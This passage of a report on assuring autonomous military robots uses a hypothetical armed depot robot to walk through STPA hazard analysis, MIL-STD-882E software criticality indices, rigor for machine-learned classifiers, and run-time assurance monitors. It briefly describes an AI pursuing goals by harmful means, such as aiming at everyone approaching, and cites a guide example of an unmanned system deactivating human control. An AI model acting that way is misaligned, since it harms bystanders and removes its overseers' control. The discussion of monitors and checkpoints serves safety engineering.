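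The students identified more distinct requirements with STPA than with the two older methods, but needed more time. They found all three about equally easy to use. The result supports the claim that analysts find more with STPA, but contradicts the claim about how much effort it takes, at least for beginners. Counting requirements also can't show whether any of them would have prevented an accident.

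In a blind test, which is more convincing, researchers give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see who finds its cause. The presentation *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a study of this kind on a high-pressure coolant injection system, and according to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA found the cause in some such tests. That is good evidence for adding STPA to the older methods, though most of it comes from the method's own developers. The older methods should still be kept, because the depot's engineers need to know how often a relay sticks.

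### Harm from a machine in working order

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide offers analysts 13 causal factors as a starting point. They include lost communications, an erroneous state, unexpected human interaction, poor situational awareness and erroneous target discrimination. The list mixes causes with results. "Inadvertent firing", for instance, is both a causal factor and one of the guide's five example mishaps. An analyst can use the list as a reminder but would still have to work out which items lead to which others.

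Four other "performance concerns" relate more directly to the machine's own decisions. The machine may meet conditions unlike its training data, carry out an order in an illegal or unethical way, obey an unauthorized person, or act on criteria it derived itself.

Training data can cause errors that are hard to notice. If every armed person in the depot's training images wore dark clothes, the software might learn to treat dark clothes as a sign of a weapon. It would perform well on test images from the same collection, but mislabel a repairman in black overalls as armed. The Department of Defense warned that testers may miss such a bias because they don't know it exists.

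A sensor can also work perfectly without supplying the information a decision requires. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft skidding with its wheels locked while its sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero. At the depot, a thermal camera might show a warm body holding a long, cold object, but even a perfectly maintained camera would not show whether the object was a rifle or a wrench.

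A machine's safe behaviour can become hazardous around other machines. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, a reasonable defence against theft. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them and they blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Two depot robots might similarly dazzle each other's night cameras with their infrared lamps whenever they met.

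Finally, a machine may pursue its goal by harmful means, which the guide calls "perverse instantiation". If the designers scored the robot on how few people reach the fence, it might learn to aim its gun at everyone who approaches, which would keep intruders away but also terrify repairmen. In one of the guide's examples, an unmanned system that is learning to get around obstructions deactivates human control and has a collision. The guide refers readers to its table of mishaps for this hazard, but the table does not mention the hazard.

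A simpler version of this problem existed before machine learning. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, during a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

### States and modes

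The false alarm in the shed, listed in the functional hazard table, is negligible only if the gun has no power there. Engineers therefore have to know which conditions can occur together. The Department of Defense defines a state as a condition of the system as designed, such as "gun energised", and a mode as a way of using the system, such as maintenance or patrol.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the depot robot has five modes: storage, maintenance, training, patrol and engagement. Its tracks can be stopped, under remote control or under software control. Its gun can be unloaded, loaded or energised. Its radio link can be good, weak or lost, and its learning function can be on or off. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 270 combinations, and more than 72,000 possible changes from one to another. A 2018 briefing on the guide's draft precepts cited an estimate that the difficulty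 of testing rises exponentially with autonomy, partly because of this "state-space explosion".

Engineers have to list all the combinations because a condition that is harmless in one, such as a live firing circuit, can kill someone in another. A practice message must never reach a live gun. DSP-7 recommends a design that prevents hazardous combinations and transitions, which also leaves fewer combinations to analyse. Of the 270 combinations, 90 include an energised gun. If an interlock cuts power to the gun unless the robot is in engagement mode with a good link and learning off, only three of those 90 remain possible.

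Later changes can undo this work. In an example from the 2021 guide, a team removed a drone's remote-control function and, with it, the code that checked all incoming messages. A corrupted message then made the software unstable, and the drone failed. The guide therefore calls for programmes to reassess safety-significant functions for every combination of capabilities that people can switch on or off.

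Engineers can't rely on a list of states and modes if the machine learns, because it may create new states and even new modes. Suppose the robot learns that it classifies people more accurately if it keeps them in the centre of the picture. If the camera and the gun share a mount, the robot now points its gun at every passer-by. The engineers' list has no entry for "patrolling while aiming at a bystander", so nobody has rated that state or built an interlock against it. The Department of Defense also noted that if only one of several identical machines keeps learning, its behaviour may come to differ from that of the others. One analysis would then no longer cover the whole fleet.

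### Robots driven by language models

The first step of a functional hazard analysis is difficult for some newer robots, because nobody can list everything they might do. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes models in which a single neural network turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Robots that use these models can handle unfamiliar objects and places, but they also inherit the errors of language and vision models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) lists sources of danger that include hallucinations, visual illusions, and movements that are too fast or too forceful.

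One response is to extend STPA to the people who build the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, in which analysts also examine commands and decisions made during development. At the depot, the choice of training images would become a control action, and leaving out images of people with tools would be an unsafe one. In the paper's own comparison, DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complex. The paper calls the additional findings unsurprising, since the analysts had more control actions to examine.

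Another response is to analyse each instruction just before the robot carries it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses a language model for this. The model checks the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, giving 12 combinations to examine. Its report includes the mechanism and severity of each hazard and a list of unknowns.

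This could catch hazards in instructions that no analyst foresaw. But if similar models analyse the task and plan the movement, they may share a blind spot, as the operator and the classifier did in the fault tree. The hazard categories are adapted from two international standards, one for personal-care robots and one for machinery in general, and neither was meant for a machine whose operators sometimes intend it to injure someone.

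Researchers have begun to test how well models recognise hazards. *CAPSafe* (2026) is a benchmark that links each cause of a hazard to a robot action and to the properties of the objects involved. The model has to judge whether the action is safe in its context, much as analysts do in STPA. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) tested five models that plan tasks from images and text. It distinguishes predicting a hazard from dealing with it, because a model can predict a hazard correctly and then propose a plan that the robot cannot carry out. For example, the depot robot might recognise a fuel truck in its path but plan to reverse through a locked gate.

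### What an analysis can miss

Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete. That is plausible as a classification, since an operator either gives a command or doesn't, and a correct command can still have the wrong timing or duration. But analysts have to think of the contexts that make a control action unsafe, such as a repairman with a wrench at dusk, and no proof can show that they have thought of them all.

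*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that people reported over a system's lifetime. This comparison would come closest to showing how well the analysis worked. Because the data would take years to collect, the results would help designers of later robots more than soldiers who work beside the current one.

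Results also depend on who does the analysis. A team that left the maintenance office out of its diagram would probably never derive the third requirement. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Teams can recover from some errors. Leveson and Thomas point out that a team that mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same scenario when it considers missing feedback in the next step. This doesn't help when an arrow is missing from the diagram.

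Intruders pose a different problem from worn-out relays because they adapt to the robot. In STPA, analysts can also ask how someone might fake, block or alter each command and each piece of feedback. But an intruder may not need to tamper with any signal. If he has seen the robot ignore people in yellow vests, he can wear one, and the robot may ignore him even though its camera image is accurate.

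Adversaries also undermine estimates of probability. In the 2018 briefing, the drafters listed enemy jamming as a safety concern. The 13 causal factors of 2021 do not name it, although they include lost communications, which jamming causes. An engineer who treats a lost link as a random fault will calculate that it hardly ever coincides with an armed man at the fence, but the two will happen together if the man has brought a jammer.

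## How does the level of autonomy change the assurance required?

Once engineers have found a hazard in a machine's decisions, they must decide how much evidence they need that the software won't cause it. In US practice, the amount depends on how severe the mishap could be and whether anyone or anything can stop the software in time. Engineers assess each function separately because one machine usually has several functions with different levels of autonomy.

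### What autonomy scales measure

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978. Its ten levels run from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. For a gun, the most important step is in the middle, between a computer that acts only if the person approves and one that acts unless the person stops it. The scale covers only how a person and a computer share a decision, so a robot choosing its path across an empty yard could have the same level as one doing so through a crowd.

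A later framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology rates an unmanned system on its independence from people and also on the complexity of its mission and environment. The depot robot would rate low for environmental complexity because it drives round a single fence, but it could rate high for independence if it patrolled all night without an operator's help.

In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense uses three modes:

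- semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop": the operator can approve important decisions before the machine carries them out
- supervised autonomous, or "human on the loop": the machine carries out its decisions, and the operator can stop it
- autonomous, or "human outside the loop": the machine can complete its task without human intervention

In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator may approve each decision as it arises or approve a set of targets in advance. If an officer authorises the depot robot in the morning to fire at anyone who cuts the wire, and it shoots a man that night, the robot could still count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody looked at the man before it fired.

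The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command uses a finer, six-level scale for AI, set out in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024). At 1A and 1B, the AI assists a person, and at 2A and 2B the two work as a team. At 3A, the AI decides and acts but a person can override it, while at 3B there is no human override. The command's safety office expected to handle requests to release systems at every level up to 3A for use by soldiers.

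These scales don't help much in designing a robot. The depot robot might steer itself, request approval before firing, and adjust its lamps without telling anyone, so it has no single level. Its level for one function may also change during a patrol, such as when the radio link weakens. If a customer ordered "a level 3A robot", the designers still wouldn't know which functions the robot should perform without approval, or how long the operator needs to override each one.

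Levels are more useful for sorting systems and planning. The Army's safety office could use six labels to say which kinds of system it was preparing to assess, and an official who hears "3B" knows that nobody will be able to overrule the software. The labels work best when engineers apply them to individual functions rather than to the whole machine.

### Hard decisions and the authority to act

A chart in the 2021 guide separates two things that people often mean by "autonomy". One axis shows how complex the machine's decision-making is. The other shows how much authority the machine has to act on its decisions, using the three modes above. Below the chart, the Department of Defense describes four classes of decision-making:

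| | Automatic | Automated | Autonomy, behavioural | Autonomy, cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Data processing | Expert system | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Complexity | Simple | Complex | Highly complex | TBD |
| Outputs | Deterministic | Deterministic | Chaotic | TBD |
| Verification and validation | Verifiable | Formally verifiable | Partially verifiable | TBD |

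"TBD" means "to be determined". For the most advanced class, the Department could not yet say how engineers would verify a function or even what its outputs would be like.

Two devices at the depot show why the axes need to be separate, since a single scale from "simple" to "autonomous" would have no sensible place for either. The first is an infrared beam across a gate, wired to fire the gun whenever something breaks the beam. Its decision is simple enough that an engineer could verify the circuit in an afternoon, but it has full authority to kill. The second is a neural network that labels people at the fence. Its decision is difficult and nobody can fully verify it, but it can only advise the operator.

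According to the guide, verification and testing become harder as a function moves along either axis, and may become dramatically harder when it moves along both. How much this matters for safety depends on the severity of the possible mishap, which the chart does not show.

In the row on outputs, "deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output. A trained classifier that has stopped learning is usually deterministic in this sense, because it gives the same picture the same label every time. But a slightly different picture, with a shadow across the repairman's wrench, may get a different label, and no one can tell in advance which shadows will change it. A programme could therefore be right to call its classifier deterministic and still be unable to predict how the classifier will label pictures taken at dusk.

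### Why software gets no failure probability

Engineers need a probability to use the risk matrix. For a relay, they can estimate it from records of similar relays. For software, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) says the probability that a single function will fail is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data, because developers generally write software for one application.

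Hardware and software also fail differently. Two relays from the same box wear out at different times, whereas software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Suppose the depot robot's software handles low light badly. It might run for a year without an incident, then fail every evening after the maintenance office moves repairs to a later shift. The program would not have changed, so any failure rate the engineers had calculated would have applied only to the old timetable.

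A classifier's measured error rate applies only to pictures like those in the test. If it mislabels ten of 10,000 test pictures, its error rate on that test is one in 1,000. An engineer who entered that rate in the risk matrix would be assuming that the fence will always look as it does in the test pictures.

MIL-STD-882E therefore uses level of rigor, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that software must receive. The more harm the software could do, and the less chance there is of stopping it, the harder engineers must look for errors. This is a reasonable way to decide where to spend effort, but the evidence it provides is indirect. According to the standard, completing this analysis and testing increases confidence that the software will perform as specified. Engineers still need a hazard analysis to find out whether the specification is safe.

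An analysis of Watchkeeper's requirements might have revealed the danger of the widened touchdown window, but only if someone had asked what the software would do with the window open at a height of 7 metres.

### From control to rigor

The method starts with a hazard and its severity. Engineers then choose one of five software control categories, which describe how much control the software has and what could prevent a software error from causing a mishap.

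| Control category | What the software does | Possible example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | Fires as soon as it detects an "armed intruder" |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which the operator must act immediately | Fires after a countdown that the operator can cancel |
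| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards | Recommends firing, after which the operator must pull the trigger and separate checks must agree |
| 4. Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | Suggests a timetable for patrols |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant equipment and supplies no safety-significant information | Stamps the depot's name on the video |

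The category and the severity together give the software criticality index, from 1 to 5. A lower number means more work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This grid resembles the risk matrix, but it does not measure risk. An index of 1 does not mean that the software is likely to fail. It determines the minimum work, and the risk that the programme must record if it leaves any of that work undone:

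| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk recorded if work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety | Medium |
| 4 | None | Specific to safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not applicable |

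Engineers must analyse the code itself in only three of the grid's 20 cells: catastrophic and critical mishaps in category 1, and catastrophic mishaps in category 2.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) turns this method into 13 tasks, from planning the safety programme to assessing changes after the system enters service. Engineers break the system down into functions, identify those that matter for safety, map them to the software design, and give each software function its own index. The depot robot's classifier, steering and video stamp would therefore get different treatment. The guide warns buyers that if the contract does not list the safety tasks, the developer's safety programme will probably fall short of what the services require.

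The terms can easily mislead someone who uses the standard with the 2021 guide. Software that acts while a person has time to stop it is "semi-autonomous" in the standard but "supervised autonomous" in the guide. In the guide, "semi-autonomous" means a person approves important decisions, which is closer to category 3. Labels can vary even within one service. The US Air Force's Arnold test centre letters the categories from A to E.

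Category 3 requires a "control entity" to complete the command, but under the 2021 guide a control entity can be software. A programme that combined the two documents could therefore have a second piece of software, rather than an operator, complete the command to fire. That might be acceptable if the second piece of software were simple, separate from the classifier and thoroughly verified, but it would add little protection if it received its information from the same classifier.

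A function's category also depends on the system it is part of, so old code can move up when engineers connect it to something new. The depot might already have a watchtower camera whose software labels people for a guard to check. If engineers connected that software to the robot's gun, it could go from category 3 or 4 to category 1 without any change to the code. The Department of Defense says that programmes should re-evaluate the categories of older functions when those functions become part of a larger group of systems.

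### One classifier, three robots

If the depot's classifier mislabels someone, the worst credible mishap is that the gun kills a repairman, so the severity is catastrophic however the robot uses the label. The control category depends on what happens after the classifier assigns the label and before the gun fires.

In one design, the software only advises the operator, who sees the label and the camera picture and decides whether to fire. A manager hoping to save money might argue for category 4, because the repairman is safe if the operator does nothing. That would give an index of 3, which requires neither design analysis nor code analysis.

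The standard's definitions count against the manager. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. A label that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", which points to category 3 and an index of 2. (By the same definition, the catastrophic and critical cells in the row for category 4 should never apply, although the grid includes values for them.)

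Category 3 applies only if the system includes several redundant, independent safeguards against each hazardous condition. One operator looking at a picture already marked "armed intruder" doesn't meet this requirement. In the earlier fault tree, operators accepted nine in ten wrong labels, so they would prevent only one wrongful shot in ten. The team could add a second sensor of a different type and the repair register, which blocks firing along an occupied stretch of fence. Without such safeguards, no category fits the design exactly, and a cautious team would use category 2, with an index of 1.

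In another design, the software aims the gun and starts a 20-second countdown, during which the operator can cancel the shot. The design is category 2 if the cancel button works independently of the classifier and the operator has enough information to judge the picture. The index is 1, so engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code.

In the last design, the countdown lasts one second, which gives the operator no real chance to notice the warning, study the picture and press the button. The software is therefore in category 1, and the index is again 1, even though the operator has the same chair, screen and button and the robot could still be marketed as "human-supervised". How long operators need in practice is a separate question.

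| Use of the classifier | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the operator, with several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| Advises the operator, who is the only safeguard | 2, on a cautious reading | 1 |
| Fires after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels | 2 | 1 |
| Fires after one second unless the operator cancels | 1 | 1 |

A supervisor without time to act therefore doesn't lower the index, but neither does one with plenty of time. The long countdown should make a wrongful shooting less likely, and the programme can take credit for that when it assesses the remaining risk. But the standard still requires the full set of tasks if software can start a sequence that kills someone unless another safeguard interrupts it.

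A supervisor can reduce the assurance required when the worst mishap is less severe. Suppose the depot replaces the gun with a laser that dazzles intruders and could permanently damage an eye. That injury would be a permanent partial disability, which is a critical mishap, one step below catastrophic. The index is 1 with the one-second countdown but 2, a less demanding level, with the 20-second countdown, so the programme no longer has to analyse the code. The programme therefore has a financial reason to claim that its operator has time to intervene, and reviewers have reason to ask for evidence from trials with real operators.

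The standard is unclear about how much time the operator has to respond. A note on category 2 covers displays that require an immediate response from the operator, and includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator never has time to spare and may have too little. The intended meaning is presumably the opposite, since the same category is supposed to allow time for intervention.

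The notes on complexity associate category 1 with interacting parallel processors and category 2 with "no parallel processing". Neural networks usually run on processors that do many calculations in parallel, so a strict reviewer might put the laser's classifier in category 1 even with the long countdown.

### When nobody can usefully read the code

The index shows how much analysis a function needs, but not whether engineers can carry it out. The infrared beam that fires the gun and the neural network that fires it after one second both have an index of 1. An engineer could analyse every part of the beam's short program. The network's program may also be fairly short, but reading it would not explain why the network mistakes a wrench for a rifle. No line of code corresponds to "wrench", because the network classifies objects using the many numerical weights it acquired in training.

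Miller and Nagy argue in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety* that critical functions require rigor, including code review, which is not feasible for functions that use machine learning. They conclude that a programme that wants to avoid code review must give the AI less autonomy.

The criticality grid shows how far autonomy must be reduced to lower the assurance required. Many people would regard adding a supervisor who can cancel the shot, which moves the system from category 1 to category 2, as the natural compromise. That would be enough for the laser. It would not be enough for the gun, because both categories have an index of 1 for a weapon that can kill. The programme would have to move the gun to category 3, where someone or something else completes each command and independent safeguards are in place.

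Even category 3 solves only part of the engineering problem. An index of 2 still requires the design to be analysed, and a neural network's design, such as its number of layers, reveals little about how it will label a repairman. The classifier makes the same mistakes in category 3 as in category 1. The reduced rigor is justified only if the other safeguards catch those mistakes, so the programme needs evidence about the operator and the second sensor as much as about the software.

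These difficulties fit the 2021 guide's warning that existing analysis tasks were likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions. The Department of Defense considered the tasks, combined with testing, sufficient for the time being. But if engineers couldn't complete them, they might be unable to certify the software, and then the whole system. The Department also said its interim measures would not fully prevent mishaps.

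Under MIL-STD-882E, incomplete tasks don't automatically stop a programme. If the work for an index of 1 is incomplete, the programme manager must record a High contribution to risk, then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk. This rule makes the missing evidence visible, but it is crude. If nobody could complete the code analysis, a carefully trained classifier and a carelessly trained one would both be recorded as High, and the official would need other evidence to tell them apart.

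The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities also allow a programme to tailor the tasks if the buyer and the developer both approve. The depot programme could replace part of the code analysis with a review of the training images, which would probably reveal more about wrenches. But the buyer and the developer may both be under pressure to deliver on time, and they need a way to judge whether the substitute is as demanding as the original.

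### Rigor for learned functions

That basis was missing in 2021. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's air systems command, listed the people with a stake in the safety of an AI-enabled weapon system. It described safety engineers in the government and at the supplier, and a member of the Navy's weapons safety review board, as knowing that the AI mattered for safety but having no set of rigor tasks for it. The entry for the weapon's user was more worrying: "Assumes that AI system is safe; unaware of lack of safety rigor". The list came from a stakeholder analysis rather than a survey, so it shows what the analysts believed, not how many people were in each situation.

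Some guidance existed by 2024. In *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) described an introductory online course on AI for system safety engineers. Its sources include the document "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". One lesson covers a criticality index for AI and machine learning functions, and another covers evidence that a programme has completed its AI rigor tasks. This is a clear advance on 2021, when NAVAIR's engineers had no such tasks. However, DeLuca and Vega didn't list the tasks or name the issuer of the guidance, so their presentation doesn't show how the new index differs from the old one or whether a programme must use it. An advanced course was still in development.

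The Army was working on its own rules at about the same time. Mutuel thought that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI, and reported that the Aviation and Missile Command had begun to update its software safety regulation. The update was to cover every software safety process that AI affects. She also listed seven safety concerns over the life of an AI system, which suggest what rigor could mean for a learned function. At the depot they might lead to questions like these:

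| Concern | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|
| Safety data | Which images matter for safety, and what hazards could errors in them create? |
| Safety coverage in training | Do the images include repairmen with long tools at dusk? |
| Limits on pruning | If engineers shrink the network to make it faster, does it still recognise rare cases? |
| Independence of training and testing | Did the test images come from the same camera on the same afternoon? |
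| Comprehensive validation | Has the team tried rain, snow and people in unfamiliar clothing? |
| Operational domain | Does the robot stop using the labels outside the conditions that the team tested? |
| Feedback from service | Do soldiers' reports of wrong labels reach the engineers? |

These questions shift much of the attention from code to data, where a classifier's mistakes are more likely to begin. Answering them would be more useful to the depot programme than reading thousands of lines of mathematical routines. The basic limitation of rigor remains, because a team could answer every question well and still not know how often the robot will mistake a wrench for a rifle.

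Mutuel also expected MIL-STD-882F, the proposed successor to the current standard, to cover AI and machine learning. According to DeLuca and Vega, the working group considering that revision can ask the Pentagon's AI office for advice. Until a new edition appears, programmes have to fit learned functions into control categories written in 2012, or get approval for tailored ones.

Researchers and regulators outside the United States have also tried to build on existing methods. *The Safety of Autonomy* proposes a systematic approach that supplements established safety engineering, with a separate framework for assuring machine learning. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) found that assuring AI has much in common with assuring traditional software but differs significantly in the low-level requirements and how engineers verify them.

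Low-level requirements are statements that a programmer can turn directly into code, such as "Close the valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar". Nobody has managed to write an equivalent set for recognising a rifle in any light and from any angle, which is usually why a team chose machine learning. The Authority warned that the resulting risks may be difficult to quantify, and said that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve these differences "without architectural mitigation". For the depot robot, architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system to limit the effects of a wrong label, for instance with a steel stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the buildings.

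## How is software behaviour that nobody fully anticipated kept safe?

PSP-9 in the 2021 guide lets a programme use software that behaves unpredictably, as long as it uses the software safely and follows current policy. The programme has to assess the risk, and the Department of Defense warned that a poor understanding of the software's behaviour and limits will raise the assessed risk. If the depot's engineers don't know how their route planner behaves on a muddy bank, they can't call the bank low risk just because the robot has never tipped over there. They can study the planner further, or add something simpler that keeps the robot upright whatever route the planner chooses. The guide gives an example of the simpler option, in which fixed stability checks stop a ground vehicle from following a route that would roll it over.

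### What makes behaviour unpredictable

The precept refers to "unpredictable, nondeterministic behavior", but software such as the depot's trained classifier can be deterministic and still unpredictable. Nondeterministic software can give different answers when it runs the same scenario twice. Probabilistic software is a type of nondeterministic software whose answers vary by chance.

| Behaviour | Example at the depot | What engineers learn by repeating one test |
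|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic | The robot turns left or right depending on which of two sensor messages arrives first | The answer can change, but the proportions may differ when the network is busier |
| Probabilistic | The planner tries 200 random routes and takes the best | Roughly how often it picks a route near the ditch |
| Deterministic but unforeseen | The classifier labels a wrench "rifle" when a shadow crosses it | Nothing new, because the answer is always the same |

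The 2018 draft of Demmick and Fornoff mentioned only "non-deterministic" behaviour, and the published precept added "unpredictable". It would be unwise to exempt the classifier, which may be the most dangerous software on the robot, even though a strict reading of the new wording could allow it. The Department's stated reason for the precept is the potential for unverified decisions, and a deterministic classifier makes many such decisions.

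The distinction matters a great deal for testing but much less for containment. A device that stops the robot before it reaches the ditch works the same way whether the planner sent the robot there by chance or because it misclassified water as tarmac. Its designers need to know where the ditch is and how quickly the robot can stop, but not why the planner might send it there.

### Deterministic checkpoints

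The Department coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a review in which a person or simpler software checks the plans of complex software. When software does the reviewing, it gives the autonomous function its task, compares the resulting plan with set bounds, and authorises the plan if it stays within them.

The guide recommends bounds on time, space and motion. At the depot, they might be:

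- duration: the robot may patrol by itself for 30 minutes, after which it needs a new authorisation
- space: it must stay on a track 4 metres wide along the fence
- motion: it may not exceed 5 metres per second or turn sharply at speed

A checkpoint can also monitor how often the software makes decisions. If the planner normally updates the route five times a second and has produced nothing for three seconds, it may have crashed, and the robot shouldn't keep following the old route.

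The definition also allows the checkpoint to be a human reviewer, but people aren't deterministic. An operator may approve a picture at the start of a night shift and reject the same picture at the end of it. The Department's main argument for checkpoints is that engineers can verify and validate them if they are deterministic software, and this doesn't apply to a human reviewer. A person may still be the better reviewer for some decisions, for instance because they know that the fence is under repair this week. But a safety board can learn very little from the claim that a system has a "deterministic checkpoint" unless it also knows whether the checkpoint is a person or verified software.

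Where neither human approval nor oversight is feasible, the Department wants programmes to consider software checkpoints, especially if AI performs a safety-significant function. Demmick and Fornoff similarly wrote in 2018 that once the human is out of the loop, deterministic bounding software becomes a real-time validator of the autonomous function. They expected that without it, the machine's novel solutions might increase hazards and reduce people's trust.

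### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The guide's example of such a checkpoint is run-time assurance, in which simple, verified software monitors complex software and takes over when necessary. For details, the guide cites *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), published by the standards organisation ASTM. Three months after the guide's date, ASTM replaced that edition with *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is still active. The practice is for aircraft, so the depot's engineers would have to adapt it, but its parts are easy to apply to ground systems.

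| Part | What it does | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work | A neural network that steers and sets the speed |
| Input manager | Checks data before the safety parts use them | Compares the laser rangefinder with the wheel speed |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is nearing a limit | Compares the distance ahead with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time | Connects the motors to the network or to the braking program |
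| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its limits | Brakes in a straight line |

In this scheme, the complex function can be anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including machine learning, an off-the-shelf car part, or a person. The other parts need more rigorous assurance if a failure of the complex function would be more dangerous. The braking monitor would therefore need highly rigorous assurance, but engineers can read its code.

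Designers set two limits. The outer limit, the predefined bounds, marks where the system stops being safe, and crossing it means run-time assurance has failed. At the inner limit, the trigger threshold, the monitor switches to the backup. The gap between them must be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch over and recover. If recovery succeeds, the monitor may return control to the complex function, but the backup can stay in control if the complex function keeps misbehaving.

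The arrangement works only where both the monitor and the backup work. ASTM expresses this as an intersection of sets:

D(RTA) = (D(RF1) ∪ D(RF2) ∪ …) ∩ (D(M1) ∪ D(M2) ∪ …)

Each D(RF) is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one recovery function works, and each D(M) is the equivalent set for one monitor. Suppose the depot's rangefinder works in all weathers, but the team has verified the brakes only on dry and wet ground. Ice is then outside the coverage, even though the monitor would still detect the obstacle. Designers must ensure that the system operates only inside its coverage, so someone or something must also check for ice on the track.

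### Why engineers built it this way

The idea comes from an earlier design called Simplex, which was first meant to let people upgrade software without stopping a factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an "upgrade paradox" in systems that run several copies of a program and take a majority vote. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the old ones outvote them, but if engineers upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the faulty copies win the vote.

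One approach is to pair programs that behave differently but satisfy the same basic requirements, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers breathing. The same approach sorts a machine's states into operational, hazardous and mishap states. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap, such as the distance between a walker and the edge of a cliff.

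Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with sorting a list. A slow sorting program that is easy to verify backs up a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

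A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no quick way to tell whether "turn left 10 degrees" is correct. Simplex uses an easier test. It accepts a command if the backup could still keep the machine safe after the machine carries it out, even if the command can't be shown to be correct. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

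### When the robot has to brake

The depot robot's monitor needs a rule for when to intervene. Suppose the robot is moving at 5 m/s towards a parked fuel truck. The monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows by 2.5 m/s every second. It travels 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres during the delay and 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore intervene while the truck is at least 7.5 metres away.

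At 6 metres from the truck, the robot hasn't broken the rule against collisions, but it can no longer avoid one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can go on obeying it. A monitor has to act before the system leaves the safe set, because one that acts only at the edge of the constraint set would detect the collision as it happens.

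The figure of 7.5 metres depends on several assumptions that a careless engineer could overlook:

| Change | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 m |
| The steering software is still accelerating at 1 m/s² during the delay | 8.7 m |
| The obstacle is a repairman walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 11.25 m |
| Wet grass halves the braking | 12.5 m |

If the team kept the threshold at 7.5 metres and the grass was wet, the robot would hit the truck at about 3.5 m/s. The team could always assume the worst case, but the robot would then stop for obstacles it could easily have driven round. Alternatively, the monitor could repeatedly simulate braking from the robot's current position and intervene when the simulated robot barely stops in time. That method adapts better to slopes and changing conditions, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that predictions further ahead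 are more sensitive to noise.

### Braking gradually with a barrier function

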